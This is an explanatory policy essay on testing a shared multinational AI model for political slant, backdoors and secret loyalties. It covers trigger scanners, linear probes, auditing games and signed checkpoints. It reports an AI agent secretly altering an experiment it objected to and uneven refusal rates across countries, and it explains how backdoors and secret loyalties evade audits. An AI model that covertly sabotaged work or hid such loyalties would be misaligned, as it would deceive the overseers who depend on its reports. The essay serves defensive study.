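The simplest way to measure a slant is to make the same request about two countries or parties and compare the answers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent about the freer ones, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

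Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, attributed the gap partly to a feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising a ruler can lead to prison, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*. This is a more innocent explanation than political favouritism, which the gap resembles.

Mirrored questions about history are harder to write. For instance, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Chinese and American officials would probably both object to that pairing, for different reasons.

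OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political slant in 2025. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions, and its grader checked whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Anthropic reported a score of 94 per cent for Claude. Both tests mainly measure the divide between the American left and right. A joint model could do well on them and still favour one member state over another, so the members would have to write their own pairs of requests. They would also need to check the grader, which could itself be slanted.

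### Finding a two-point slant

Suppose the members compare the joint model with a version trained without state C's data. They ask both about C's fishing dispute with a neighbour and count the answers that favour C. If the true rates are 52 and 50 per cent, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

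The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a difference between 60 and 50 per cent, fewer than 400 answers from each model would be enough. The formula assumes independent answers, so the testers should use many different questions. If they repeated a hundred questions 98 times, they would learn a lot about the models' answers to those questions but much less about their answers on fishing in general.

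A computer can collect and grade 9,800 answers in hours, so a known topic is easy to check. But an insider could choose any topic, such as a port, a vaccine maker or a pipeline route. If the members test 1,000 topics in the same way, they need almost 20 million answers, and about 50 topics will look suspicious by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, they need about 30,000 answers per model on each topic, or 60 million altogether. A project with its own data centre could probably collect that many answers. Thinking of the right topic and writing fair questions about it is harder.

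Researchers are working on methods that don't require choosing a topic in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of two models and looks for patterns that only one of them has. Researchers used this method to find one pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Alibaba's Qwen3, and linked both to agreement with the Chinese government. To test the link, they strengthened and weakened each pattern while the model answered 30 questions about China. The method could give a joint project a list of differences to investigate, though a slant on one fishing dispute would presumably be harder to spot than general agreement with a government's positions.

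### Whether a slant is the least of the worries

Banerjee and Aarne rank slant low on the assumption that testers can find it. They see the main obstacle to testing as institutional, and want the American government to hire testing staff and require neutrality in the models it buys. But they admit that official assessments of bias could easily become politicised, which weakens the case for their ranking in a joint project.

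 A national government can decide what it means by neutral and test for that. Member states may have no shared definition.

Existing tests already show the difficulty. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China partly if it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Chinese law, meanwhile, requires models to reflect "core socialist values", as Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* notes. The makers of C-Eval, a widely used Chinese test, complain that English-language tests favour knowledge of the regions that produce them, according to the China Media Project (2025). Comparing a model with other models doesn't avoid the problem. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that its comparison models were mostly Western and that others might have given different results.

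A test can show that the joint model favours state C without showing that anyone tampered with it. C's newspapers may take C's side, and its raters may sincerely agree with them. An insider who wanted the same result would choose the same newspapers for training and give the same ratings. Testers can't distinguish the two cases from the model's answers alone. They sometimes can from records, for instance if these show that someone changed the rating instructions after the members had approved them.

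Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about a strong slant on an obvious topic, which the members could find and argue about before release. A weak slant on an obscure topic is more serious, because testers may miss it and whoever benefits from it can call it an honest difference of opinion.

### Mixed panels and published rules

It is uncertain whether a slant can be removed once a model has it. Banerjee and Aarne say that further training on human ratings can suppress the obvious signs, but subtler ones often remain. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. The American company CTGT had a better result when it trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The new model described the detention of Uyghurs that a DeepSeek model had denied, according to Semafor's *Censorship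 in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The findings may be compatible, since CTGT trained a separate model, while the Swedish agency looked at products built on the Chinese models themselves.

Rating panels from several states could prevent some slants. In the earlier example, a fifth of the raters always chose answer A, which raised its average share from 50 to 60 per cent. If those raters all came from one state, the project could score five national panels separately and use the middle result. The panels would score 50, 50, 50, 50 and 100 per cent, so the middle result would be 50. This protects against one dishonest panel, but not against three that cooperate or a slanted instruction that all five follow. It also discards the result of an honest panel that is the only one to notice a real error about its own country.

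Published behaviour rules would give the members something more definite to test than neutrality. They might agree, for example, that when two members dispute a border, the model must state both claims and endorse neither. A tester can check an answer against that rule without deciding who owns the land. The members would still have to agree on which borders are in dispute, and a state that considers its own border settled may refuse to call it disputed.

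## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

Mirrored questions can reveal a slant, but testers may not think to ask a question that exposes a backdoor or a secret loyalty. To find either in a finished joint model, testers have to guess the circumstances that trigger it or find traces of it inside the model.

### Questions from outside and a look inside

In a black-box test, testers send the model questions and read its answers. They need little more access than an ordinary user, though some tests also require them to write the first words of the model's reply. In a white-box test, they examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. This requires the model's files, or at least a machine that runs the model and records its activations.

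Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by guesswork alone. If the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

Some methods need extra material, such as a clean version of the model for comparison. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover triggers, assumes that a realistic defender can't count on having one. A joint project often couldn't be sure it had one, since every version it had trained might contain the same tampering.

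### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that finishes in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the company wants to sell guaranteed approval to some applicants.

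Their first result applies to any classifier, however the company trained it, but only when testers can do nothing except submit inputs and see the outputs. The company adds a check for a digital signature to the model. The check needs only a public key, so the model doesn't have to contain the private key used to make signatures. The company can then make tiny changes to a customer's application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that it carries a valid signature and the model approves the loan. Without the private key, the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the model treats differently from the way an honest model would. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern encryption depends on them.

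A tester who can read this model might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. The tester still couldn't trigger the backdoor. The members of a joint project could therefore know that someone had built a backdoor but be unable to show what it does.

The second result covers testers who have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to a much smaller class of models, simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but share a hidden pattern. To reach a decision, the network multiplies each output of the first layer by a learned weight, adds the results and looks at the sign. With two outputs, the sum might be:

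3 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.2 = 1.3, which is positive, so the model approves

Adding the secret key to the input flips the sign of every first-layer output:

3 × (−0.5) + (−1) × (−0.2) = −1.3, which is negative, so the model refuses

The attacker can use the agreed training method and data, and needs to tamper only with the source of randomness. To tell the rigged numbers from properly random ones, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. One weakness of this backdoor is that anyone who sees a single altered input can learn to alter others.

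### What the theorem leaves open for language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume it could contain a backdoor. Their results don't establish this for every language model. The first result has little bearing on testers who hold the weights. The second concerns networks with a frozen random layer, whereas training a language model changes its weights repeatedly for weeks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

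*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the white-box result to models trained by any method, provided that the trainer then obfuscates them, scrambling their inner workings while keeping their behaviour the same. The proof needs stronger cryptographic assumptions. A joint project could refuse to accept an obfuscated model, since its members want to be able to inspect it.

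An insider who can only poison data has less power than the attackers in these proofs, who control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that such an insider can't get the protection of cryptography. Suppose training can teach a model the rule that sets off the backdoor from 1,000 examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not. A defender who obtains 1,000 examples of the same kind can then run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the insider can't plant it this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but couldn't be recovered by the defender.

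The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which the testers of a new joint model would not have. It also covers reconstructing a rule but not discovering that a backdoor exists. It would be more useful after an incident, when the project's logs might contain conversations in which the backdoor activated.

The Dual EC case suggests having every member contribute to the random numbers, so that no single insider could rig them. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a way to do this that works as long as at least one contributor is honest. But it protects only the random numbers, so the members would still have to check that the rest of the training went as agreed.

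### Probes that recognise a trigger in use

A linear probe is one of the simplest white-box tools. Researchers run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, record the activations and calculate the difference between the averages. If the averages are (2, 1) and (5, 2), the difference is (3, 1). They then multiply a new prompt's activations by these numbers and add the results:

activations (4, 3): 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15

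activations (1, 2): 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

The prompt with the higher score is more like the second set. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* research. They fitted the probe without using the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it still identified triggered prompts with an AUROC of over 99 per cent. This means the probe gives a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 times in 100.

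As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, detecting that a model is about to misbehave is a different problem from finding the trigger. A probe scores only the prompts it receives, so before release it helps only if the testers include the trigger. After release, it can score every prompt that users type, but triggers may be so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the project gets about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

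### Scanners that look for the trigger

A scanner searches for the trigger before anyone has used it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on three signs. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner starts by getting the model to repeat fragments of its training data and looks for suspicious strings in them. Second, when a trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become unusually predictable. Third, a distorted or incomplete trigger often works too, and in some models one piece of it is enough. If any one of the three words in the earlier example set off the backdoor, the testers would have only 50,000 words to try, which would take less than a minute.

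According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply, missing about one in eight. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent, so an alarm is too uncertain a basis for accusing a government. In a harder test on six models that had learned to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

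The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. A joint model with 500 billion would be about 36 times as large, and the error rates might differ at that size. The scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

Memorised poison can be harder to find in other backdoored models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for it in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence. For their detector, they train a public model that they assume is clean to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The testers then give both models a much wider range of prompts and read the ones on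 which their activations differ most.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The two models differed greatly on these prompts, and noticeably on similar prompts that didn't contain the trigger. A tester could therefore get a clue to the trigger's subject without guessing the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the ranking of the top ten groups of prompts, with 1 being perfect. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. An attacker who tried to evade the detector couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

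These are good results for a method that starts with no information about the trigger. But the detector only lists prompts to investigate, which doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The researchers also deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they thought any large collection would contain them. That assumption seems reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter, but less so for one about a particular shipyard in a small member state. The public model might have a backdoor too, so the project should probably repeat the test with models from several developers.

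The essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. One reason it gives is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. The scanner and the comparison method have since weakened that argument, because both found traces before any trigger appeared. Its other reason, which holds up better, is that models contain countless harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". A search for anything unusual will find many of these, and in a joint project, people from governments that may not agree would have to decide which ones matter.

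### Auditing games

Researchers can use an auditing game to measure how well a whole team of testers performs, rather than a single tool. One team trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different amounts of access try to discover it. Marks and colleagues introduced a game of this kind in 2025. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but methods that examine the model's internals could recover the objective. These methods used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate patterns that people can then try to interpret.

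A joint project could run its own test by having a small group plant a harmless hidden behaviour in a copy of the joint model and asking the project's testers to find it. This would give the members a detection rate for their own model and staff, which no published experiment can provide. The project would have to keep the copy isolated from the machines that serve users.

### Loyalty without a fixed trigger

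An insider who plants a simple backdoor chooses the trigger and the model's response in advance. With a secret loyalty, the insider chooses whom the model should serve, and the model works out how. It might give poor advice on a tender one day and leave an awkward fact out of a briefing the next. A scanner may therefore have no trigger phrase to reconstruct and no fixed reply to recognise. The two can also be combined, as in a loyalty that stays dormant until someone enters a password.

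A secret loyalty has to favour somebody, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders something definite to look for. The trigger could be almost any string of characters, but testers on a project with seven members can start by checking whether the model favours any of the seven.

Lamerton and Roger tested how much it helps to know the principal. They ran five black-box tests, with prompts written in advance, on seven models that secretly favoured one politician in certain circumstances, and varied how much information the auditors had.

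| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The principal, but not the circumstances | 0 to 17%, depending on the test and the model |

None of the 3,150 answers covered by the first three rows revealed the loyalty. Knowing the circumstances alone did not help. An automated auditor, an AI agent that makes up its own questions as it goes, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones unless it knew both the principal and the circumstances. Even then, the results were hard to interpret. One untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, so testers need untouched models for comparison.

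Auditors can also compare one possible principal with another. When auditors who knew the circumstances asked one of the models about the real principal, 18 per cent of the answers revealed the loyalty. The figure was 4 to 8 per cent when they asked about four other politicians instead. A joint project could compare its member states in the same way. Testing seven states in 1,000 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 140,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think that searching every combination quickly becomes too expensive. A project with its own data centre could probably run this search, but it would still have to think of the right situations, and the principal might be a party or a company rather than a state.

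Reading the training data worked better. An AI model rated how worrying 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training sets looked. In a set with 12.5 per cent poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. In a set with about 3 per cent poison, one of the top three was. Even 3 per cent is far more poison than 250 documents in a billion, and this method might miss the harmless-looking poison that Draganov and colleagues studied.

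All these audits of the finished models were black-box tests. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods might succeed where theirs failed. It is still unknown, though, whether the probe that worked on sleeper agents would also work on models trained more thoroughly to deceive.

### Would an audit catch a loyalty today?

In January, four months before these results, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models, but that this might change as models get better at keeping secrets. That guess now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties. It may still be right for a model that looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation, since testers would have many more chances to notice. Lamerton and Roger's study did not test such a model. Forethought also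 called its note rough, and expected that loyalties activated by a password would be very hard to catch in audits. The failed audits used only ten prompts for each test, and a government could run many more.

The note's more lasting contribution is its account of what a tester needs from the rest of the project. It describes three plans. Under Plan A, a developer keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing the model or its standing instructions afterwards. Under Plan B, the developer does the audits and prevents replacement but has no complete record of the data. Under Plan C, it does only the audits.

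An audit provides little assurance under Plan C, because someone can release a different model from the one that passed. Preventing this is a matter of ordinary security rather than better tests. Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies were in this position when the note appeared. A joint project could move from Plan C to Plan B with fairly little effort by checking the model's hash at release and giving every member read access to the servers.

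Under Plan B, testers have to imagine what an insider might have wanted, whereas Plan A gives them a full record of the data to search for evidence of it. If a set of example answers mentions one port surprisingly often, they know to question the model about that port. The insider also has to hide the poison from anyone who may read the data later, perhaps with better tools. Forethought expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient and sees it as a stopgap while developers build the records for Plan A.

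### One team of testers or one from each state

A single international team could pool scarce experts and computing time, and the project would need to give only one group access to the weights. But an insider on that team, or a friend of one, could learn every test in advance. Forethought warns that an attacker who can repeatedly try attacks against the defenders' tests may have a very strong advantage, and suggests keeping some details of the audits secret even within a company. In a joint project, the simplest way to do this is for each state to have its own team and keep its tests secret from the others.

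Suppose five states each have a team with a 30 per cent chance of finding a certain backdoor, and one of the five planted it. The chance that at least one of the other four finds it is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, or 76 per cent

This holds only if the teams use different methods. If all four rely on the same scanner, they will probably miss the same backdoors. Keeping the tests secret makes this worse, because the teams can't see when they are duplicating one another's work. They could at least tell each other what kinds of method they use.

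Separate teams also produce more false alarms. If each of the five teams has a 5 per cent chance of raising one on a clean model, the chance that at least one team does so is about 23 per cent. A state that wanted to embarrass another could also invent a secret test after the fact and announce that the model had failed it. To prevent this, each team could write down its questions and pass mark before it receives the model, and give the others a hash of the document. A team that raised an alarm would have to publish its test, and the other teams would repeat it on the same checkpoint. The team could not use that test again.

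A national team that finds a backdoor planted by another state may also have a reason to keep quiet, because its own government might prefer to use it, much as the intruder at Juniper took over an existing weakness. A mixed team would find it harder to hide the discovery, since people from several states would see the result. A joint project therefore probably needs both a mixed team that runs the agreed tests and reads the training data, and national teams that run their own tests.

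National teams that want to look inside the model need its weights, and every extra copy makes theft easier. The project could let them work in a shared facility, but whoever runs the machines there might be able to record their secret test questions. It could reduce that risk by giving each team its own isolated machine and wiping it afterwards in front of the other teams. The tests should come after the last change to the weights, because an insider who can still edit the model after testing could tamper with it without having to evade the tests.

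## Shared approval, code review and divided access

An insider can swap a model after testing, or add data after review, only if the project lets one person do so alone. Armies, banks and the people who run the internet's address system divide dangerous tasks so that nobody can complete one alone. A joint project can copy most of their rules, but it has to divide tasks between governments as well as between people, because two colleagues may take orders from the same ministry.

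### Rules from the armed forces and bookkeeping

Two-person integrity means that no one may carry out a sensitive act alone. The American armed forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. An AI project could easily neglect that last condition. If a diplomat who cannot read the training code countersigns changes to it, only one person is checking them.

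Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a computer protection mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, so one accident or one dishonest person is not enough to unlock it. The paper also sets out the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access that the job requires. An engineer who adjusts the step size, for instance, does not need permission to edit the training data.

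Separation of duties divides a process so that no person or group controls all of its steps. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, based its model on company accounting. In a simplified version, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the bill. A clerk who did all three could pay a friend for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson wanted computers to enforce the division and to let staff change important records only through approved programs.

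They acknowledged that the method fails if employees conspire. Their remedy was to pick the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

### The key ceremony for the internet's address system

Computers look up names such as example.org in a hierarchy of directories, with the root zone at the top. Digital signatures have protected the root zone since 2010. They depend on a secret root key, and anyone who could use it unobserved could vouch for a false directory. IANA, part of the American non-profit ICANN, manages the root zone. According to its published schedule, *Key Signing Ceremonies*, people usually meet four times a year to use the root key to sign the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months.

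The meetings alternate between a site in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three must attend (Filip, *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, 2023). The device holding the key normally needs the credentials of three of the seven to work (BTW Media, *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*). ICANN staff, external auditors and staff from Verisign, which prepares the working keys, also attend (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023).

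The officers' credentials are smart cards that stay in safe-deposit boxes at the site. Under IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* (2024), each box opens only with two keys, one held by the officer and the other by the employee who leads the ceremony. That employee may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, two other people open the safes. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers says the job also includes watching everything and checking the seals and serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags.

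Cameras film every ceremony. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and outside auditors' certificates. It also broadcast the ceremony of 12 February 2025 live, and anyone can still check what happened by watching the recording through IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*.

A joint project could copy the boxes and cameras quite easily, but two other features would be harder to copy. The volunteers come from many countries but don't represent governments, so they don't take orders from a ministry. Verisign also prepares its request a month or two ahead, so the participants know which keys they should be signing. Nobody can say in advance what a model's weights should be after another week of training. Signers of a checkpoint would therefore be approving the process that produced it, which they would have to check separately. BTW Media warns that "ritual can imitate control", and a ceremony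 to sign weights that nobody had checked would be an example.

Ceremonies are also slow. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires the organisation to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, but a training run may need several decisions in a day. A joint project should probably keep ceremonies for rare events, such as fixing the random starting weights or releasing the model, and use quick electronic approval for everything else.

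### Dividing up a training run

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise every change to a dataset or a filter. In a joint project with seven members, the division might look like this:

| What changes | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The state that supplies it | Data reviewers from two other states | Storage staff, who can add files but not edit them |
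| Training code and filters | An engineer | Two engineers from other states | An automatic system that accepts only approved code |
| Rewards and rating instructions | The post-training team | One reviewer from each state | The raters' managers |
| Settings, such as the step size | The research lead | A duty engineer from another state | The data centre's operators |
| The checkpoint in use | The training team | Signers from at least four states | A loading program that checks the signatures |

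The machines have to enforce the division of access, because people can get around a written rule. At xAI, somebody bypassed the review process and altered Grok's prompt. If the storage system rejects any file without two valid signatures from other states, an engineer can't skip the review when the reviewers are unavailable.

In an emergency, such as a cooling failure at 3 a.m., one operator must be able to stop the run at once. This is fairly safe because the team can restart from the last approved checkpoint. Changing the code or data to get the run going again is riskier, and should still need a second person on call. This rule has to apply to the site director too, because letting the director approve changes alone would in effect give one state the power to tamper.

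### How signed checkpoints block a swapped model

A signature on a checkpoint's hash shows who approved that checkpoint. Each signer uses a private key to sign a short statement that gives the checkpoint's step number and hash, the previous checkpoint's hash, and the versions of the code and data in use.

That night an insider replaces the file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. When the machines next load the checkpoint, they calculate its hash again and get d27e. Nobody has signed a statement about d27e, so the loading program rejects the file. The insider would need enough signers' private keys to approve the new file, or would have to alter the loading program, so changes to that program need especially careful review.

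The insider might instead bring back an older checkpoint with genuine signatures, such as one saved before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests. The loading program should therefore also check that the step number is the latest approved.

A signed hash still doesn't show whether the model was tampered with earlier, so if someone swaps the model at step 99,000 and nobody notices, the signers will approve the model trained from it at step 100,000. Banerjee and Aarne suggest running automatic tests on every checkpoint and including the results in the signed record. They would ideally also store the weights, data batch and random seeds for every update, but they admit this would take too much storage. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, so copies from 100,000 updates would take up 100,000 terabytes.

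### Approval by any k of n states

The project can require signatures from any k of its n members rather than all of them, as the root key requires three of seven officers, so that one absent official can't stop the work. For some purposes, such as unlocking encrypted weights, the members can split the key itself using secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979.

As a small example, take 7 as the secret and let any two of three states recover it. Someone hides the 7 in a formula:

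f(x) = 7 + 5x, modulo 17

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. State A receives f(1) = 12. State B receives 0, the remainder from f(2) = 17. State C receives 5, the remainder from f(3) = 22.

The formula describes a straight line, and two points are enough to find a line. When A and B put their shares together, they see that the value went from 12 to 0 in one step. That is a change of −12, the same as 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from A's share gives the secret:

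12 − 5 = 7

B and C also find a change of 5 per step. Going back two steps from B's value of 0 gives −10, which is 7 modulo 17, the same secret. A and C see a change of −7 over two steps, which equals 10 modulo 17, so they also get 5 per step and the same secret. A alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits a line through A's point. To require three states instead of two, the project would add an x² term. Real systems use very large numbers, so nobody can guess the secret.

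When a secret is split into shares, whoever combines them sees the whole secret and might keep a copy. For approving a checkpoint, it is simpler if each state signs with its own key and the loading program counts the signatures. There is then no shared secret to steal, and the record shows which states approved.

### Why reviewers' nationality matters

Suppose each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of secretly helping an insider. If two reviewers are independent, the chance that both do so is:

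0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent

If both reviewers obey the same state, one order can compromise them both, and the chance that they fail together may be as high as 2 per cent, 50 times the risk if they were independent. A third reviewer from the same state would not reduce that risk.

Choosing reviewers at random can still produce a pair from the same state. If 8 of 20 reviewers come from one state, both members of a random pair will come from it about 15 per cent of the time (8/20 × 7/19). The project should exclude anyone from the proposer's state and any pair from the same state, then choose at random from the remaining pairs. A state that wanted to push through a harmful change would then need accomplices from two other countries, and could not be sure that they would be chosen.

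Nationality is a rough guide to loyalty. An Italian engineer on loan from a French ministry should probably count as both Italian and French, and two people whose posts depend on the same supplier shouldn't count as independent. The rule may also cause resentment, since it treats colleagues as possible agents. But it applies to everyone from the start, whereas introducing it after a suspicious incident would amount to accusing someone.

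The rule is hardest to follow for text in languages with few speakers. A Finnish reviewer, for example, may have to explain each doubtful passage to someone from another country.

### The ByteDance intern

An insider can disrupt AI training without any government's help. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in its commercial technology team. The company said rumours of damage to 8,000 processors were exaggerated. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the intern was frustrated with how the team shared out its resources. He had allegedly exploited a weakness in software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to put destructive code into models that colleagues also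 used. Training became unstable, and the machine-learning team could not work out why.

ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company said the tampering had affected a research project but none of its official projects.

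In October 2026, the intern gave Bloomberg a milder account, saying that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong. A court had found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *挑战李飞飞*. The award is a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and breach of contract is a narrower finding than deliberate sabotage of a model.

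An industry source quoted by Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, blamed a lack of "permission isolation", meaning limits on which files and machines each person can reach. The source also recommended real-time monitoring but conceded that it takes a lot of money and coordination between departments. Permission isolation would have helped on either account of what happened, because it can prevent an intern from stopping other people's programs to take their computing time or putting code in shared models. If ByteDance had required a second person's signature on every shared file, the intern would also have needed an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

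ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* reprinted a more alarming allegation from anonymous people who claimed to be the intern's former colleagues. They said he had attended the daily meetings about the faults and adjusted his attacks to what he heard there. Nobody has publicly verified this, but a joint project should plan for it. The people who might have caused a fault often know the system best, so the project will want them at these meetings. It could let them answer questions but restrict the list of theories and the copies of the logs to a small group from several states.

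Member states and their researchers will compete for computing time. An engineer who sabotages a rival's experiment out of annoyance could easily look like a foreign agent, and the other members might blame a government that had nothing to do with it.

### What code review catches

Reviewers often miss flaws even when they are looking for them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known weaknesses. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience did not necessarily do better.

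In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues tested 146 developers on a code change with a common security flaw. Some found the flaw only after the researchers warned them it was there, and 60 (41 per cent) still missed it. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.41 × 0.41). The real figure would probably be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for others too.

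Neither study reproduced the conditions of a joint project, where reviewers know the code and can question its author. But an insider can also choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and can try again if a reviewer spots it, because the reviewer will usually just ask for a correction. A single bug is weak evidence of tampering, so the project should record these corrections and look for patterns worth investigating, such as five bugs by the same person that all weaken the data filter.

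Code review covers only the code that reviewers see, so it won't reveal poisoned training data. It also helps little if the machines run something other than the approved code, a problem that reproducible builds address.

### When AI writes most of the code

People may soon be unable to read all the code that a project produces. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't measure how closely people read that code. If 100 engineers on a joint project used AI agents that proposed 1,000 changes a day, and two people each spent 15 minutes reviewing every change, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. That would occupy more than 60 of the engineers full time.

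The project would have to choose which code people review. The code that loads data, filters it, calculates rewards or checks signatures is a small part of the total, and two people from different states could review every change to it. An AI reviewer and automatic tests could handle most of the rest, such as the code that draws charts. The project would also need to prevent this other code from altering the code that people review, since an insider could otherwise hide a malicious change in the charting code.

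The AI agents themselves may tamper with the work. In 11 of 20 runs of a simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

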